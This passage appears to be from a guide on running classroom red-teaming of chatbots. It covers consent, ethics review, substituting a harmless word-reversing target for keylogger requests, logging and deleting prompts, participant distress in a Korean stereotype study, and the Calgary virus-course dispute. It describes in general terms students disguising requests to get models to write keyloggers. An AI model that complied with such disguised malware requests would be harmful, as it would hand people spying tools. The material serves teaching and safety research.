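The rules for children are stricter. The exemption for surveys and interviews doesn't cover those with children, and the one for harmless activities covers only adults. The exemption for normal educational practices does apply to children, so a survey that forms part of a study of teaching could arguably be exempt. Under Boise State University's *Guidelines on Normal Educational Practices*, however, survey or interview research with children isn't exempt. HHS (2024), the US health department, updated its rules in October 2024 without substantive amendments. Studies that aren't exempt must meet separate requirements for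 parents' permission and the child's own agreement. At Baldwin, both the girls and their parents signed permission forms, as a board would probably have asked.

An instructor who thinks a study is exempt should still ask the review office to confirm it before the first survey, since many universities don't let researchers decide this themselves.

### Consent from students whom the teacher grades

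Students may agree to join a study because they worry about their marks. Heverin promised in the forms that refusing would bring no educational disadvantage. All 12 students in the class took part, perhaps because they were keen, but a teacher with so few students also knows who has refused. In the far larger Virginia Tech course, about 10% of the students who completed both surveys declined to let researchers use their answers.

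The usual remedy is for somebody who doesn't grade the students to explain the study, collect the consent forms and keep the forms from the teacher until marks are final. The form should have separate questions about doing the exercise and releasing the data, because a student may enjoy attacking a chatbot but not want her reflections quoted in a published paper. Removing names gives limited protection in a class of 12, where the teacher and other students can probably recognise who wrote what.

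### Approval for the attack itself

A review board decides whether researchers are treating people properly. Its approval doesn't authorise an attack on a computer, and under the federal definition, approved research must still meet "other institutional and federal requirements". IT staff need to know about automated attacks that might set off alarms or slow a shared service, and the university's lawyers may need to read the provider's contract. Consent from IT staff or lawyers doesn't permit an instructor to study the students.

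At the University of Calgary, students in a course that began in autumn 2003 wrote their own computer viruses. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the approval process, which did not concern research on people. University lawyers drew up an agreement that every student had to sign. Technical staff, anti-virus researchers and an independent reviewer checked the laboratory's design and rules. The department also agreed with campus security what guards should do in an emergency, and arranged for cleaners to stay out. For a code-word game on a local model, an email to the IT department is probably enough.

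### A keylogger or a harmless program

The Baldwin students tried to get models to write a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The exercise tested safeguards that developers had built for a real purpose, and it let the girls compare models.

Keylogger code is easy to find online, so the replies would have helped a professional criminal very little. The risk is that a student with working code and a few minutes at a classmate's or teacher's laptop could collect passwords. Checking whether the code works also means running it, and if nobody does, the class knows only that a model wrote something that looks like a keylogger.

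An instructor can replace the keylogger with a harmless stand-in by telling the model never to write a program that reverses a word. Students can disguise their requests in the same ways and safely run whatever they get. As a compromise, the instructor can keep the real request but cut off each reply after about 40 tokens, which is normally enough to see whether the model has refused.

| Goal | What students can learn | What remains unknown | Main risk |
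|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogger, full reply | How safeguards against real malware differ between models | Whether the code works, unless someone runs it | A spying program on a student's laptop; a breach of the provider's terms |
| Keylogger, reply cut short | Whether a model refuses or starts to comply | Whether the rest would have been usable | A breach of the provider's terms |
| Forbidden word-reversing program | How disguises get round an instruction, with a result that students can test | How the model treats requests for real malware | Very little |

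For a high-school class, the word-reversing program is the better choice. As with a code word, students can't use it to rank developers by how well they protect against real harm, but the teacher can use published results for that comparison.

### From the log to deletion

Even when a university class has permission to test a real safeguard, a student may obtain harmful output, such as a keylogger. Before the exercise, the instructor should decide what the worst successful reply could contain and exclude anything that would be illegal to create.

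The student logs the model's version, the date, the settings, the kind of attack, the number of tries and the result. The student saves the prompt and reply in a separate file and lists only the file's number in the log. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, used a similar record in a South Korean study in which people attacked chat models to elicit stereotypes about themselves. Each participant had a workspace with fields for the model, a harm rating, the reasons for the rating and the full transcript. The Baldwin girls recorded their attempts in Google Sheets, which is convenient, but if the whole class can open the spreadsheet, every student can see the others' successful attacks. The spreadsheet may also keep text that somebody thinks they have deleted.

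The prompt needs as much protection as the reply, because anyone who has it can probably get the reply again. Calgary's virus laboratory had no network connection, and students couldn't bring in storage media or take them out. They dropped unwanted printouts through a slot into a locked cabinet. A room like this would be largely pointless for a chatbot exercise, since a student can remember a prompt and type it at home. For most classes, it is enough to let only the student and the instructor see the prompts and replies, and to ban sharing successful prompts in group chats.

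In the written report, the student describes the kind of attack and why it seems to have worked, then says that the model returned about 30 lines of code that appeared to record keystrokes. The code stays in the restricted file, where a marker can check it. Heverin's paper leaves out the girls' code but prints two of the disguised requests that worked. Printing them does little harm when the goal is a keylogger, but it would be careless if the goal were more dangerous.

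Offensive text needs a different approach because the aim is to avoid upsetting readers. Kim and colleagues put a warning at the start of their paper and then print translated examples. This is reasonable, since readers need the examples to judge whether the replies were discriminatory.

If a provider's own safeguard failed, the instructor should send a single report for the class, giving the exact prompt, the model version and how often the attack worked. The class then keeps the details private for an agreed period. A leak of the instructor's own code word isn't worth reporting to anyone else. It's best to find the right contact before the first session. Aycock and Barker concede that if a virus had escaped, they couldn't have been sure of reaching the right people at anti-virus companies in time. Heverin doesn't say whether anyone told the models' developers which attacks had worked.

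Staff on the Calgary course withdrew students' access straight after the last deadline, shredded the printouts, wiped the hard drives and cleared the printer's memory. They kept the security-camera images and signed agreements in a safe for a while. A chatbot class can do something similar by deleting prompts and replies but keeping the scores and a record of who had access. Before deleting anything, it should wait until students can no longer appeal their marks and the provider has confirmed that it can reproduce any reported problem. Copies may remain in chat histories, downloads and backups, and the provider may keep one that the class can't delete.

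### Distress among people who attack models

The study by Kim and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how this work can affect people. They recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans look down on. In a 45-minute session, each participant tried to get a chat model to produce demeaning replies about such graduates. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

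Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the session. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers call a large effect. If the changes followed a bell curve, distress rose for about 86% of people, or 17 of the 20. A rise was therefore common, but it may not have been severe, since a small increase in nearly everyone would give the same result. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma, and their regard for their own group fell, though this last result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of about ten the researchers tested. Individual self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly.

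Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and passive acceptance of what the model said about them. Because the sample was so small, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly one in two. The researchers offered a week of free counselling afterwards, and nobody reported lasting distress.

The study had no comparison group, so we can't say how much of the change came from insults aimed at the participants' own group. Forty-five minutes of any hard task, with researchers watching for signs of distress, might raise the ratings somewhat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the lack of long-term follow-up.

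Most participants were still positive about the experience, and 14 said the session was too short. Participant 8 found the replies painful because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", but suggested that schools should make red-teaming compulsory. Participants were proud when their attacks succeeded, but success meant reading an insult. One man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented himself as inferior to provoke the model.

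Commercial content moderators do a much heavier version of this work. Kim and colleagues cite research in which moderators, especially those who review child sexual abuse material, had symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress at levels comparable to those in emergency workers. Moderators see such material repeatedly, so we can't predict from these findings how a student will feel after an hour with a chatbot. But the findings are a good reason not to make students repeat upsetting work week after week. Unlike moderators, red-teamers also have to think up the harmful requests, and there is little research on how that affects them.

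### Opt-outs and limits on content

Instructors should not assign students to elicit abuse of a group they belong to. Asking for volunteers from that group in front of the class is hardly better, because it singles them out. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study applied individually after reading a warning, and the researchers excluded seven of the 117 applicants when screening for symptoms of trauma. At the same rate, a class of 30 would include about two such people, though applicants who had described painful experiences may not resemble an ordinary class. Teachers should not give students a trauma questionnaire, so they have to compensate for the lack of screening by using milder content.

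The right to stop isn't enough. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who left early, but only one person asked to stop, ten minutes before the end. At least four of the five with worrying reactions therefore carried on. Students who want a good mark may find it even harder to leave. They should be able to choose an alternative task for the same marks, without giving a reason, either at the start or partway through. Calgary let students who wouldn't sign the agreement transfer to any other computer science course, which was generous, but changing courses is a big step for someone who objects to a single assignment.

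Kim and colleagues also suggest counting safe replies as achievements. In a class, this would mean giving a well-documented refusal the same marks as a successful attack, so students would have one less reason to keep pushing for something worse. The researchers gave participants a short meditation and a debriefing, but didn't test whether either helped. A debriefing is still worth including because several participants took the replies as society's real opinion of them. The instructor can explain that the model was pushed into producing these replies and that they don't show what people think.

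The sensible default for a compulsory assignment is a goal that nobody would mind reading aloud. Optional work on stereotypes can suit adults who choose the subject themselves, provided that sessions are short and the instructor messages them a few days later, since some reactions come late.

### The dispute over Calgary's virus course

The University of Calgary announced in 2003 that fourth-year students would learn to write viruses, worms and Trojan horses (malicious programs disguised as useful ones). It expected 16 students in the course, according to IT World Canada. Courses on malicious software already existed in the United States and Europe, but ITBusiness.ca reported that Calgary's was different because its assignments involved creating such software.

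The anti-virus industry objected strongly to the virus-writing course. Two professional groups said in a joint statement, reported in eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, that students could learn all they needed by taking apart existing viruses. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told Times Higher Education that everybody in the anti-virus community thought the course "an appalling idea" (*PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'*, 2003). *School without thought* (2003), in the trade publication Virus Bulletin, also opposed the course, though at least one reader wrote in to disagree. John Aycock, who taught the course, replied that professionals who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one, and the university refused to drop the course.

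The industry's concern about risk was reasonable, because a virus can spread without its author and a single careless student could have harmed thousands of strangers. Calgary isolated the laboratory and spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before letting students in. Students worked in pairs, and neither could use a machine unless both had logged in. Aycock and Barker report no security problems during the first run, but they admit that nobody had measured whether the lessons, the agreement or the pairing made any difference. The absence of problems in the laboratory is also little evidence of what students did after they graduated.

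Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reports that Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware in 2005. The response was warmer this time. The chief executive of SurfControl, a filtering company, said it would rather hire engineers who had already learned how such things work, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. Employers may have come to value these skills, but spam also worried people less than viruses, and the warmer response isn't evidence that the first course was safe.

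The fear of an escape hardly applies to ordinary jailbreaks, because a prompt can't spread unless someone sends it. It applies more to attacks on agents, where planted text can keep taking over systems after the class ends. But a prompt is easier to misuse than a virus in that anyone can paste it into a chat window, including someone who never took the course.

### Misuse after hacking courses

Some evidence suggests that students use attacks outside the lab after learning them. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes labs in which students sent false address messages to redirect or block other computers' traffic. They practised on an isolated network, and their overall performance improved. But each time students did the exercise, network records showed a considerable rise in malicious messages from their laptops on the university's real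 network.

The repeated pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. We can't tell from it how many students were responsible, since one laptop can send thousands of messages, or whether they meant any harm. Some may have been showing off to a roommate. But the students were still attacking a network without permission, after a lesson that was supposed to confine the attacks to a laboratory.

*Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula* (Trabelsi and McCoey, 2016) gives the same warning about misuse as *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, the book chapter mentioned earlier. Both rely on the same kinds of data, so their warnings shouldn't count as independent findings. Trabelsi and McCoey recommend that students practise both attack and defence alongside lectures.

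The risk of misuse also grows with the size of the course. If one student in 100 later used the skills to do something seriously wrong, there would be a 15% chance of at least one such person among Calgary's 16 students, and it would be practically certain among the 785 in the Madras game. Precautions that suit a small seminar may therefore be inadequate for a large introductory course. A harmless goal is also the only kind that staff can realistically supervise in a course that large.

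These findings apply only partly to language models. Trabelsi's students learned a technique that most people couldn't have worked out on their own, while many people jailbreak chatbots without any training. A lesson on simple ways to disguise a request probably adds little to what a curious student can find online. A lesson on automating attacks or retraining a model may add more. The temptation to misuse what they learn could be greater, though, because students already use chatbots every day and the university can't see what they do on personal accounts.

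### Whether defenders need to attack

The usual reply to these concerns is that people can't protect a system without knowing how attackers break it. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* cites academics and practitioners who hold that view, and others who think students with this knowledge make better security administrators. Calgary's critics didn't dispute the need for this knowledge, only the claim that students had to create something new to acquire it. Mink's inconclusive comparison of attack and defence courses doesn't settle the question.

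The critics' argument is convincing when the aim is to learn how attacks on language models work, because a student can see why a disguise succeeded by reading the log. It is much less convincing when the student has to test a defence, because known attacks are a weak test. Students who will build defences need practice in inventing attacks, and they can get it by trying to make a model reveal a code word, without asking it for a keylogger.

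A university with its own assistant could test whether the exercise leads to misuse. It would count attempts to break the assistant's rules in the weeks before and after the exercise, among students who took the course and similar students who didn't. A larger rise among those who took the course would suggest that the course was responsible. Since the assistant's logs would identify people and might get them into trouble, this would be research on human subjects, and a review board should see the plan first.
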